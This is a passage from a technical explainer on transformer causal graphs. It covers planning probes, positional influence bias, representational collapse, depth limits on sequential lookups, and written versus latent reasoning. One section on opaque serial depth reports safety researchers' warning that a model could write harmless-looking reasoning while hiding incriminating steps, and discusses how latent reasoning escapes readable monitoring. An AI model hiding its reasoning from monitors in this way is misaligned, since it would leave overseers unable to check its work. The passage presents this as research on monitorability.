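Training a model to predict several future tokens at once made little consistent difference to the horizon, although it raised accuracy on the longer paths from 60% to 85%. This method directly rewards a state for helping to predict later tokens, whereas ordinary training does so only through attention. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) notes that major training runs have used this method.

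Shared information can arise without planning, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat it as a direct measure of planning. For example, the list of connections in the prompt already narrows down which node can come just before the goal. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives several reasons why a state might reveal valid alternatives: the state may encode relations in the environment, the model may have worked out the consequences, or the decoding method may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives.

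On ordinary text, hidden states appear to carry information about only a short stretch of what comes next. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input) to predict the token several places ahead. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline based on word frequencies alone. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that predictions also get worse with distance when models write out their reasoning, except on tasks with a regular pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, *ParaScopes* (2025) finds about as much information about the coming paragraph as one would get from seeing 5 to 10 tokens of it.

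### Planning in larger models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has a representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They argue that being able to predict a future word from a hidden state isn't enough. For example, a probe can predict many future tokens for a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model has nothing to plan.

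In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose between "a" and "an", it has to anticipate "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they analysed in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always chose "a". They used auxiliary networks to break down the MLPs' computations into recognisable features, and found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong.

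This is planning by their definition, but it isn't pre-caching. "Accountant" helps predict the next word, so even myopic training would reward the model for representing it. A model can therefore have a small myopia gap and still do a lot of this kind of planning.

Rhyming couplets require a model to look further ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen recount that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model produced that word, and that altering the feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

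In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found a simpler process. The model began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it attended back to the end of the first, retrieved the sound and produced a rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the models did not prepare the rest of the line for the new rhyme, since the words leading up to it made it no more likely than the original words had.

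Ma and Rui compared the information a probe can read from a model's hidden states with the information the model uses. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe could predict the second line's rhyme from the state at the line break, before the second line began. They then replaced the states of all layers at one position with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that took on the new rhyme.

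| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break for the rhyme. Replacing the state of the first line's last word in a single layer worked well for changing the rhyme in the model's early layers, but much less well from about layer 30, by which point the line break already held the original rhyme. In the other models, the second line's rhyme depended directly on that last word. A probe could also read the rhyme at the line break, but that copy had almost no effect.

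The copy in Gemma-3-27B looks like pre-caching, since the rhyme word comes about eight tokens later and probably does little to predict the first word of the new line. It's hard to be sure without a myopic version of the model. Size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models, as the Llama model is more than twice as large. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also tested rhymes. Ma and Rui report that most of the open models it tested, up to about 30 billion parameters, used the last word rather than the line break. Ma and Rui's own percentages come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, so the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is more reliable than the exact figures.

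## Why do some tokens have more influence on the prediction than others?

Earlier tokens can reach the prediction by more routes through the causal graph than later ones. A route from position j takes L steps, one per layer, and has to move forward by T−j positions in total. The number of ways to divide these moves among the steps is

```
routes(j) = C(T-j+L-1, L-1)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With five tokens and three layers:

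| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routes to the last state | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

For the Space Needle prompt, GPT-2 small has 18,564 routes from the seven embeddings to the final state. Exactly two thirds of them start at "The", and only one starts at "downtown". (This treats staying at a position as one kind of step. Counting the residual copy and the position's attention to itself separately would give "downtown" 4,096 routes.)

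Some routes through the graph affect the prediction far more than others, so we need to weight them before judging how much each token influences it. Counting every route equally would wrongly credit "The" with two thirds of the answer "Seattle".

### Weighting the routes

Suppose that every position attends equally to all the positions it can see, so position i gives each of them a weight of 1/i. Suppose also that the attention average replaces the old state, with no residual copy. The weight of a route is then the product of the weights along its arrows. With three tokens and two layers, the first token has three routes to the last state:

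```
1 → 1 → 3:    1  × 1/3 = 6/18
1 → 2 → 3:   1/2 × 1/3 = 3/18
1 → 3 → 3:   1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18
```

The first token's routes add up to 11/18 of the weight, the second token's to 5/18, and the third's to 2/18. The first token has half of the routes but 61% of the weight because position 1 can attend only to itself, so its hidden state contains no content from other tokens.

If each new state is instead half the old state and half the attention average, a quarter of the weight skips attention in both layers and stays with the third token. Half goes through attention once, which spreads it evenly over the three tokens. The last quarter goes through twice, which splits it 11 : 5 : 2 as before. The tokens' shares become, in order, 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72. The middle token now has the smallest share, so the profile is slightly U-shaped.

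The U shape depends on how much attention contributes at each layer. When attention contributes half, the U has already disappeared at four layers, where the third token has less weight than the second.

| Layers | Share of attention in each update | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | all | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 | one half | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 12 | all | 99.95% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
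| 12 | one half | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 | one tenth | 36% | 21% | 44% |

### Why the mask favours the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the pattern in the attention-only rows is general. In a network made only of causal attention layers, the first token's share of the weight approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who measured pre-caching.)

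Tracing the weight backwards from the last state shows why. At each layer, the weight on a position spreads over that position and earlier ones. Weight that reaches position 1 stays there, because position 1 attends only to itself. Softmax gives every allowed position at least a small weight ε, so a fraction of the remaining weight moves to position 1 at every layer. Up to a constant factor, token j's share after L layers is at most (1 − (j−1)ε)^L. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices don't grow without limit from layer to layer, since otherwise no single ε would work for all layers. It makes a similar assumption about the value matrices.

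Wu and colleagues connect this result to attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, most often the first token. As evidence, they cite experiments with a mask that makes the first K tokens visible to all positions. For this mask, their theory predicts that the weight ends up on all K tokens, and sinks do appear on all K. But the theorem doesn't require sinks. With uniform attention, the first token still ends up with nearly all the weight, even though no layer gives it more attention than any other token. Why trained models also give it more attention within a single layer is a separate question.

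Position encodings can work against the mask. ALiBi, for example, lowers each attention score by m for every token of distance, which multiplies the weight of a token x positions back by a factor that shrinks like e^(−mx). Over L layers, the total weight of that token then behaves roughly like the route count times this factor:

```
C(x+L-1, L-1) · e^(-mx)      largest near  x = (L-1) / (e^m - 1)
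```

With m = 0.5, the peak is about 17 tokens back in a 12-layer network and about 35 tokens back in a 24-layer one. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards the end of the text, and more layers move it towards the beginning. These distances are rough because the proof gives the weights only up to constant factors.

### Splitting the last state by input token

In an attention-only network, the weights also divide the last state into one part per input token. With one head per layer,

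```
h_T^(L) = Σ_(j=1..T)  P_Tj · V h_j^(0)
```

Here P_Tj is the total weight of all routes from position j to position T, and V is the product of the value matrices of all the layers. Every token's embedding is multiplied by the same V, so the tokens' contributions differ only because of their weights P_Tj and their embeddings.

The formula is exact, but P_Tj doesn't measure the effect of changing token j, because replacing a token also changes the attention weights that make up P. A token that contributes almost nothing to the sum can therefore still determine where a later position attends.

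The MLPs of a real transformer prevent an exact split of this kind. Suppose one number inside an MLP receives +2 from "Space" and −1 from "Needle", and the MLP sets negative numbers to zero. Together they give 1, while separately they would give 2 and 0. The 1 can be divided between the two words in more than one way, so any method that attributes the last state to input tokens has to adopt a convention.

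### Adding the residual copy

Trained transformers don't put all their weight on the first token, so something in them must counteract the mask. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add the residual copy to the calculation. In their model, layer l multiplies the weights by

```
R^(l) = (1 - λ_l) · I + λ_l · A^(l)
```

where I leaves every state at its own position, A^(l) contains the attention weights, and λ_l is the share of attention in the update. They prove that weight drifts towards earlier tokens with every layer, and towards later ones when λ is smaller or when the position encoding favours recent tokens. The first token takes all the weight in the limit of infinitely many layers if the λ's add up to infinity, and it doesn't if they add up to a finite number. A fixed λ of any size therefore still leads to collapse eventually.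 A real model has a finite number of layers, so the theorem can't classify it as one case or the other. What matters for a real model is the total of its λ's.

Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ_l in ten trained models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, by comparing the lengths of the state before attention, the attention update and their sum. They compared the resulting weights with each token's measured influence, defined as how strongly the probability of the predicted word responded to a tiny change in that token's embedding. They averaged this influence over many texts (1,000 in the main experiments). The mismatch between the two profiles is the average distance the weight would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

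| Share of attention (λ) | Average mismatch |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in every layer (no residual copy) | 0.62 |
| 1/2 in every layer | 0.60 |
| Estimated for each layer | 0.09 |

In a text of 256 tokens, 0.09 is about 23 positions and 0.60 is about 150. An equal mix, assumed in many earlier analyses, did little better than leaving out the residual copy. The measured profiles were often U-shaped.

For the models with ALiBi, the prediction used only the mask, the distance penalties, the number of layers and the λ's, not the content of the text. It came within 0.03 in one Falcon model with 7 billion parameters. In a further test on six models, the attention updates were rescaled, and the theory correctly predicted in all 24 comparisons whether influence would move towards the beginning or the end. This is better evidence than the fit alone because it checks what happens when λ changes.

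### A U shape before training

The λ's come from trained models, so we can't tell from the match how much is due to the architecture and how much to training. Chowdhury (2026) makes this objection in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* and studies untrained networks instead. With random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so all scores are close to zero and attention is nearly uniform. The three-token calculation above is then a fair approximation of the whole network, leaving out the MLPs.

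For long texts, there is a closed formula. Let x = j/T be a token's place in the text as a fraction and α the share of attention in each update. (Chowdhury writes L for the length of the text and H for the number of layers. Here L is still the number of layers.) The last token keeps a weight of (1−α)^L through the residual copy alone. The rest spreads over the text with density

```
ρ(x) = Σ_(r=1..L)  C(L,r) α^r (1-α)^(L-r) · (ln 1/x)^(r-1) / (r-1)!
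```

where r is the number of layers in which a route passes through attention. Routes that do so only once spread evenly over the text, since the last factor is 1 for r = 1. The more often a route passes through attention, the more it favours the beginning.

Chowdhury tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, using random weights and texts of 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured rankings of positions by influence were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.99). Removing the rotary position encoding changed the results very little, as expected, because rotating random vectors leaves them random. In untrained GPT-2 models, influence followed the same pattern across positions.

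The result is convincing for untrained networks, but the formula supports less than the paper claims. The abstract calls the middle of the text a "factorial dead zone", with influence of order 1/(L−1)!. This holds if α = 1, where there is no residual copy. With α = 0.1 and 24 layers, the density halfway through the text is about 0.46, roughly half the average. In Chowdhury's own measurement of the untrained Qwen2, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest, a far smaller gap than a factorial drop would produce.

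Every term of the sum is constant or falls as x increases, so the influence declines through the second-to-last token and then jumps at the last one. The right arm of the U is therefore only one token wide. "Lost in the Middle" found that language models answered questions best when the relevant document was near the beginning or end of a long prompt. Such a document is many tokens long, so the residual copy of the last token can't explain why models make good use of one near the end. In the trained Qwen2, the raised influence covered the final 10 to 15% of the text, so the wider arm presumably comes from training, perhaps with help from the position encoding.

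### Over-squashing and collapsing states

The final state of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers whether the text has seven tokens or a thousand. Graph neural network researchers use the term over-squashing for the loss that occurs when information from too many nodes has to fit into one fixed-size vector. Lee describes the usual measure, which is how much a node's state changes when another node's input changes slightly.

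Barbero and colleagues applied this idea to decoder-only transformers in 2024. They treated the attention weights as fixed and replaced normalisation by a constant β for each layer, and derived a limit on the influence of token j:

```
‖ ∂h_T^(L) / ∂h_j^(0) ‖  ≤  K · Σ over routes ( product of step weights )

step weight = w / β,  plus 1 if the route stays at the same position
```

The left side is the size of the derivative, and K is a constant that depends on the model. The sum has more terms for earlier tokens, and Barbero and colleagues use this to explain why models find information at the beginning of a text more easily. They attribute the advantage of recent tokens to training.

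This sum is only an upper limit on a token's influence. A token with a small sum must have little influence, but a token with a large sum may also have little, so we can't tell which of two tokens has more influence by comparing their sums.

Their other result, representational collapse, concerns prompts that a model should distinguish but can't. If two texts are identical except that the second repeats the last token, their final states become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer, provided that the effect of position encoding fades with distance.

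For example, suppose a ten-token question comes before a row of ones, and attention is uniform. With 50 ones, the question receives 10/60 of the weight, and with 51 it receives 10/61, a difference of about 0.003. With 500 and 501 ones, the difference is about 0.00004. If the computer keeps only three significant digits, it loses a change that small in a number near 1, and the model must give both prompts the same answer.

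In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference between the final states for two such rows was near the limit of the computer's precision at about 50 digits. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied, and a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" at about 300 digits, though it did much better when the zero came first. The theorem about repeated tokens doesn't cover this case, because the two rows the model confuses end in different digits. A hint that the digit was "not necessarily a 1" helped a lot, so the states must still have contained information about the zero. These results are for 2024 models on unusually repetitive text.

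### Influence through other tokens

A position's attention weights determine how much information it takes directly from an earlier token, but they give less control over what arrives indirectly. In the Space Needle prompt, position 7 could give "Space" no attention weight in any layer and still receive information about it through the states of "le" and "is". Attending less to "le" would reduce this indirect information, but it would also reduce everything else position 7 receives from that state. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) calls the set of indirect routes between two tokens their runway.

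Lee and Clark argue that the attention weights don't reflect part of what builds up in this way. Suppose indirect routes add the same vector δ to the state at every position. Each key then changes by the same amount, so every score for a given query shifts equally. Softmax cancels this shift, leaving the attention weights unchanged. Because the weights add up to 1, the average of the values still contains the full contribution of δ and passes it on to the next layer.

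Their remedy lowers the attention from position d to an earlier position m when the state at m resembles the state at d−1, the token just before d. They reason that the state at d−1 already contains the information m would contribute. They trained a standard and a modified model, each with 450 million parameters, on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested whether the models could find a five-digit passkey hidden at various depths in longer texts. At 1,216 tokens, the standard model's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve across depths. The modified model was more accurate at every depth, and its curve was not U-shaped. At 1,280 tokens, the modified model found the passkey more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the standard model.

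The modified model has the same causal graph as the standard one, with the same mask and the same number of routes from each token, so the graph doesn't force a model to neglect the middle. It is less clear whether indirect routes caused the standard model's U, because the method measures the similarity between two states, not how much information arrived indirectly. Reducing attention to similar tokens might help for other reasons. Both texts were also longer than any the models had seen in training, and standard models often fail at such lengths anyway. At the normal length, loss improved by only about 0.02, and training was 31% slower.

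### From influence to behaviour

Most of this evidence consists of derivatives, which describe the response to very small changes, and replacing "Space" with "Eiffel" is a large one. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.999, slightly changing that token's key barely alters the weight, yet removing the token would change the head's output completely. Derivatives are also small at the model's output when it is confident, because the derivative of a softmax probability P contains the factor P(1−P), which is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and about 0.01 at P = 0.99. An average over many texts therefore mostly reflects those where the model was unsure. Herasimchyk and colleagues checked their profiles by blanking out tokens, which doesn't rely on derivatives, and report that the results support the comparison.

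A more specific weakness of Chowdhury's measurements is that the program takes the derivative of the sum of the logits, because differentiating every logit separately would take a lot of computation. The sum measures how far the logits rise together, but raising them all equally doesn't change the softmax output. In an untrained network this probably doesn't matter, because the same matrices process the content of every position and only the route weights differ. After training, a token could have a large effect on the sum and very little on the predicted word, or the reverse.

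Leaving out the MLPs has a similar drawback. An MLP can amplify or erase what a route carries, depending on the hidden state it receives, but it can't create new routes. With random weights, its effect is roughly the same at every position. For trained models, the close fit found by Herasimchyk and colleagues suggests that these effects largely average out over 1,000 texts, but in a single prompt they may determine which tokens have the most influence.

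Training did not remove the starting bias in Chowdhury's comparison. Tokens in the middle still had the least influence in the trained Qwen2, and the ratio of highest to lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. New peaks appeared at the boundaries between documents, so the model had learned to respond to content as well as position. Low average influence doesn't necessarily mean poor retrieval, because most words in the middle of a long text have no bearing on the next word and a good model should mostly ignore them. Both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk and colleagues say that they haven't established a link between influence and retrieval.

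Wu and colleagues measured retrieval in small attention-only networks that had to find the label of a matching item among eight. When the matching item was equally likely to be at any position in the training examples, deeper networks favoured the beginning more, as the paper's theorem suggests. The networks favoured both ends, in a U shape, only when they had position encodings and the training examples placed the answer at the first or last position, so the bias in these networks depended on the training data as well as the mask.

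Chowdhury also argues that training can hardly correct the bias, because tokens in the middle receive weaker learning signals and so "update" more slowly. But training adjusts the same weights for predictions at every position, so whatever the model learns about using recent tokens also applies in the middle of a text. The model could still get little practice at finding things far back in a text.

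A single attention head can overcome the dilution that uniform attention causes. If 2,048 positions have equal scores, each gets a weight of about 0.0005. If the head learns to score the relevant token 7.6 higher than the others, that token gets about half of the weight, and its information reaches the last position in one step.

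## How many successive steps can the graph carry out, and what does writing text add?

Each route from the text to the prediction goes up one layer at a time, so it has L layer updates (12 in GPT-2 small) however long the prompt is. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer to a circuit that gets wider but no deeper as the input grows. A wide circuit can do many things at once, but a lookup that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer.

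The causal mask also prevents results from reaching earlier positions. If the model works out at position 7 that a question is about Seattle, the computation at positions 1 to 6 can't use this. If an earlier passage needs to be reinterpreted with Seattle in mind, that has to happen at position 7 or later, using keys and values that the model computed for the passage without that information.

### A lookup in two steps

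Suppose a prompt contains two tables, followed by the name Ann and the date 9 May. The first table gives the colour of the buses in each city on each day of the year, and the second gives the city where each person lives. Each table entry is one token. The model has to state the colour of the buses in Ann's city on that date.

| Layer | Prompt ends "Ann, 9 May" | Prompt ends "9 May, Ann" |
| --- | --- | --- |
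| 1 | finds the name Ann | finds Oslo in the home table, and the date |
| 2 | finds Oslo | finds the colour for Oslo on 9 May |
| 3 | finds the colour for Oslo on 9 May | |

The table shows what the model can retrieve at the last position in each layer. With the last two tokens swapped, the model needs one fewer layer. In the first prompt, it can retrieve Oslo at the position of "Ann" in layer 1, but it can't look up the colour there because the date comes later.

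A model with only two layers could still handle the first prompt. In layer 1, the entry for Ann in the home table would collect Oslo's colours for all 365 days. In layer 2, the last position would retrieve the whole list, and the MLP would pick out the colour for 9 May. This takes one less layer, but a single hidden state has to hold 365 colours instead of one.

### The limit for L layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that a small decoder can't avoid this trade-off when the prompt is long enough. Their task, called sequential function composition, is a chain of lookups in L tables:

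```
i_1 = z_1( i_0 )
i_2 = z_2( w_1, i_1 )
...
i_L = z_L( w_(L-1), i_(L-1) )
```

The z's are the tables, i_0 is the starting value, and the w's are extra inputs. In the prompt, the tables appear in reverse order, from z_L to z_1, followed by i_0, and the last token contains all the w's. The bus puzzle is the case L = 2, where z_1 is the home table, z_2 is the colour table, i_0 is Ann, and w_1 is the date.

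Without the w's, the transformer could combine the tables in parallel. One layer could look up the results of z_1's entries in z_2 and those of z_3's entries in z_4, and the next layer could join the two pairs. Each layer would double the length of the chain, so 16 tables would need only five layers. Putting the w's at the end prevents this, because the earlier positions have no information about which entries to combine.

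For the proof, Chen and colleagues turn the transformer into a game, the autoregressive communication model. Each block of the prompt (a table, the starting value or the w's) becomes a player, and there is one round per layer:

1. Each player sends everything it knows to the players earlier in the prompt.
2. Each earlier player replies with a short message, based on the question and what it knew before the round.
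3. The player who asked keeps the replies, and the earlier players forget the question.

The forgetting corresponds to the causal mask. A reply can contain at most 2Hdp bits for each token in the asking player's block, where H is the number of attention heads, d the length of each head's vectors and p the number of bits per number. That is enough to send the sum of the weighted values and the sum of the weights, which are what attention needs from an earlier block. The players can send more in their questions than a transformer can in its queries, and they can do any calculation between rounds, so if they fail, a transformer of the same size also fails, whatever its MLPs compute.

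In the bus puzzle, the player with the date first queries the colour table for 9 May without knowing the person or the city. In round 2, it can add Ann's name, but the colour table still has no information about where she lives, because the home table comes later in the prompt, and a short reply can't cover every city.

The general proof extends this argument round by round. After each round, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible tables that would all have produced the same replies. After L rounds, two versions of z_L remain that the last player can't tell apart. They differ in the entry that determines the answer, so the player must get one of them wrong. The earlier tables have to be much larger than the later ones, because replies grow with the asking player's block and a player could otherwise send its whole table.

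The result for a prompt of n tokens is:

```
an L-layer decoder fails whenever   H · d · p  ≤  n^( 2^(-4L) )
```

With one more layer, a small model can solve the task using one attention head per layer, doing one lookup at a time. An encoder has no causal mask, so it can send the w's to all positions in the first layer and then use the doubling shortcut. It therefore needs far fewer layers for long chains. A decoder that writes down each intermediate result needs only one layer.

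| Tables (L) | Layers in a small decoder | Layers in a small encoder (at most) | Steps written by a one-layer decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 16 | 17 | 9 | 16 |
| 64 | 65 | 13 | 64 |

This was the first limit for multi-layer decoders that did not depend on an unproven conjecture. The proof relies on the causal mask, and proving a comparable limit for encoders would settle long-standing questions about circuits.

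At realistic sizes, however, the formula rules out nothing. For L = 2, the exponent is 1/256. With GPT-2 small's 12 heads of 64 numbers at 16 bits each, Hdp is 12,288, so the prompt would need more than 10^1000 tokens before the theorem excluded a two-layer solution. A model also counts as failing if it gets even one possible input wrong. The theorem shows that depth and width aren't interchangeable in general, but real models may fail on much shorter prompts or do well on typical inputs.

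Other researchers have since extended the result. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) adapts the proof to models that mix full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the lookup task to find a function that a shallow quantum circuit can compute but a small transformer of fixed depth can't.

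The limit does not apply to every problem with several steps. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026), which proves a related bound for state-space models, explains that such a bound carries over to another task only if composition can be converted into that task without using more resources or changing the order of the information. Many problems have shortcuts. For example, a model doesn't have to add a thousand numbers one by one.

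### The order of real prompts

Order also affects ordinary prompts. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions in which the answer options come before the passage they refer to. The options' hidden states can't depend on the passage, so only later positions can compare the two. Repeating the options after the passage closed much of the accuracy gap with prompts that put the passage first, as did letting the model reason step by step.

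*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) repeats the whole prompt. With models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families told not to reason, repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. When the models could reason, the benefit was small or absent.

Each token of the second copy has the whole first copy among its ancestors in the causal graph. The longest path still has L updates, so the second copy gives the model information in a more useful order but adds no depth.

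### What a written token adds

When a model generates text, the graph continues past the prediction, and the chosen token becomes a node of its own. Most programs pick it at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it has two parents, the last state and a random draw u:

```
h_T^(L) → x_(T+1) → h_(T+1)^(0) → ... → h_(T+1)^(L) → x_(T+2)
             ↑                                           ↑
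            u_1                                         u_2
```

The generated text is a fixed function of the prompt if the program always picks the most probable token, or if it draws tokens at random but we fix the draws in advance. Otherwise, chance can change all the text that follows. If "Seattle" and "Bellev" were equally likely, the draw alone would determine which one became input to later positions.

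The new arrows from a last-layer state to a token and from the token to layer 0 let information return to the bottom of the network. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that written tokens are the only way for information to flow from later layers back to earlier ones. After n generated tokens, the longest route to the next prediction is

```
(n + 1) × L updates
```

For GPT-2 small, that is 1,212 updates after 100 tokens. Information on this route has to pass through the identity of a single token 100 times. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, and some of those may come from random sampling rather than the state.

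Later positions also read the key-value cache, which carries much more information but adds no depth. The output of layer 5 at position 7 can enter position 8 only in layer 6 or above, so a route that uses only the cache has at most L updates, however many positions it crosses.

The two links complement each other, because a written token can affect where later positions look. In the bus puzzle, a two-layer model given the harder prompt can find Oslo and write it down. At the new position, it reads the date in layer 1 and finds the colour in layer 2. "Oslo" takes only a few bits, but the model can use it to pick the right entry from a table still in the cache.

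Extra tokens add depth only if their identity depends on what the model has computed. If a program inserts a row of dots before the answer, the model computes at more positions in parallel, but the longest path still has L updates.

### Erasing the written steps

He and colleagues proved a general version of this point. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach as the input grows. If we replace the written reasoning with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens or a repeat of the question, accuracy can't exceed this ceiling, however the model is trained.

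To test the theory, He and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where each input is a list of elements from a finite group (a set with a rule for multiplying its members) and the answer is their product. One group, A₅, has 60 elements, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Models that wrote the running product after each element solved lists of every tested length, from 8 to 128. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased these steps before the answer. Models trained to answer directly solved only short lists, although models with more layers solved longer ones.

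The last result is the clearest sign of the depth limit because the models have different numbers of layers. The theoretical limit for A₅ is less certain than the theorem of Chen and colleagues because it depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption about circuits.

He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens of the reasoning lowered accuracy as much as erasing it, but shuffling whole sentences did not lower accuracy.

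These results are weaker evidence about depth. Nobody knows the limit that depth sets on such problems, and finished reasoning often states the answer, so the model only has to copy it. In experiments by He and colleagues that kept only the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. Models trained to reason in writing may also do worse without it than their depth would allow.

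Safety researchers care about the limit because it affects how much a model can work out without writing readable text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures the limit as the longest stretch of computation between interpretable points such as generated tokens. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define those points more strictly. They find that the measure closely follows the number of layers in most open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the graph depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

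The measure counts elementary operations with two inputs, so a longer prompt adds a little depth within each layer. Adding up 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 10 rounds, and a million numbers takes 20. A low score also doesn't guarantee that the written text reveals everything important. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning while hiding the incriminating part.

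### Feeding the hidden state back

Some experimental models use the last hidden state itself as the next input instead of reducing it to a token first. This is called latent reasoning. The arrow from h_T^(L) then goes directly to h_(T+1)^(0), with no random draw in between.

| Link to later positions | What it can carry | Extra updates on the longest route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen token | about 17 bits | L |
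| Cached keys and values | over a million bits per token in Gemma 3-4B | none |
| Last hidden state, fed back | 65,536 bits for 4,096 numbers at 16 bits | L |

Six latent steps in GPT-2 small extend the longest route from 12 updates to 84 without producing a readable token. Sheffield and colleagues don't count latent states as interpretable, so every latent step raises their measure. They are most concerned about designs that could keep taking latent steps through an entire context window.

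*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models use these steps. It tested two methods, Coconut and CODI, on versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 with up to 4 billion parameters. Coconut gradually replaces written reasoning with latent steps during training. CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. Each model took six latent steps before answering.

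In the first experiment, they set the state of one latent step to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 10 to 20% or more of the answers changed in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, mostly fewer than 10% did. The effect varied from step to step, often peaking in the middle, and was generally smaller in stronger models.

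Judging by these numbers, the models seem to make limited use of the depth available to them. Most answers stayed the same when one step was erased, but if an answer depended on a chain through all six steps, erasing any one of them should nearly always change it. Some of the unchanged answers were presumably already wrong, and the model may also have stored the same information at several positions. Erasing a step by setting its state to zero is crude, but five other ways of replacing the state gave a similar pattern across steps in the one CODI model with reported results.

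Li and colleagues also made the models answer after one, two or more steps. On CommonsenseQA, the models solved most of the questions they ever solved within the first few steps, while on GSM8K the number solved often kept rising until the sixth. But this number includes every question that the model had answered correctly at least once, even if a later step made the answer wrong again. It therefore can't fall, and lucky guesses add to it, especially on a multiple-choice test.

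In their third analysis, Li and colleagues changed one step and measured how much this altered the answer's probabilities read from each later step. The strongest effect was usually on the next step in models that reasoned in words, but often on a more distant step in latent models, and frequently on the last step in one of these, Coconut. They interpret the more distant effects as influence that bypasses the steps in between.

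The measurement includes every route from one step to another, so it doesn't establish a bypass. A disturbance that grew as it passed through steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 would also have its largest effect on step 6. Ruling this out would require changing the first state while holding the intermediate states fixed.

The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. For models that reason in words, Li and colleagues represent a step by the last-layer state of its final token, which can affect later positions only through the choice of the next token. In a latent model, the corresponding state is the entire input to the next position, so the same change removes much more information, whatever route that information takes afterwards.

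Finally, Li and colleagues looked at yes-or-no questions on which repeated random runs of the same model gave both answers. When they scored "yes" and "no" in the model's usual answer format, one already scored far higher at the first latent step. A separate readout of the hidden states gave both answers substantial probability until the last step, when one became dominant. They conclude that the output favours an answer before the model's internal state has settled on it. However, a readout that can't detect which answer a state favours would also give both substantial probability, so the early steps may be less undecided than they appear.

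## Which model designs change the graph?

In the standard graph, each state has an incoming arrow from every state in the layer below at the same or an earlier position. Many current models depart from this, mostly to save memory and computation on long texts. The changes affect patching experiments, which copy a state from one run of the model into another, and blocking experiments, which stop one position from attending to another. Either kind can mislead a researcher who assumes arrows the model lacks or overlooks arrows it has.

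### Parallel attention and MLP

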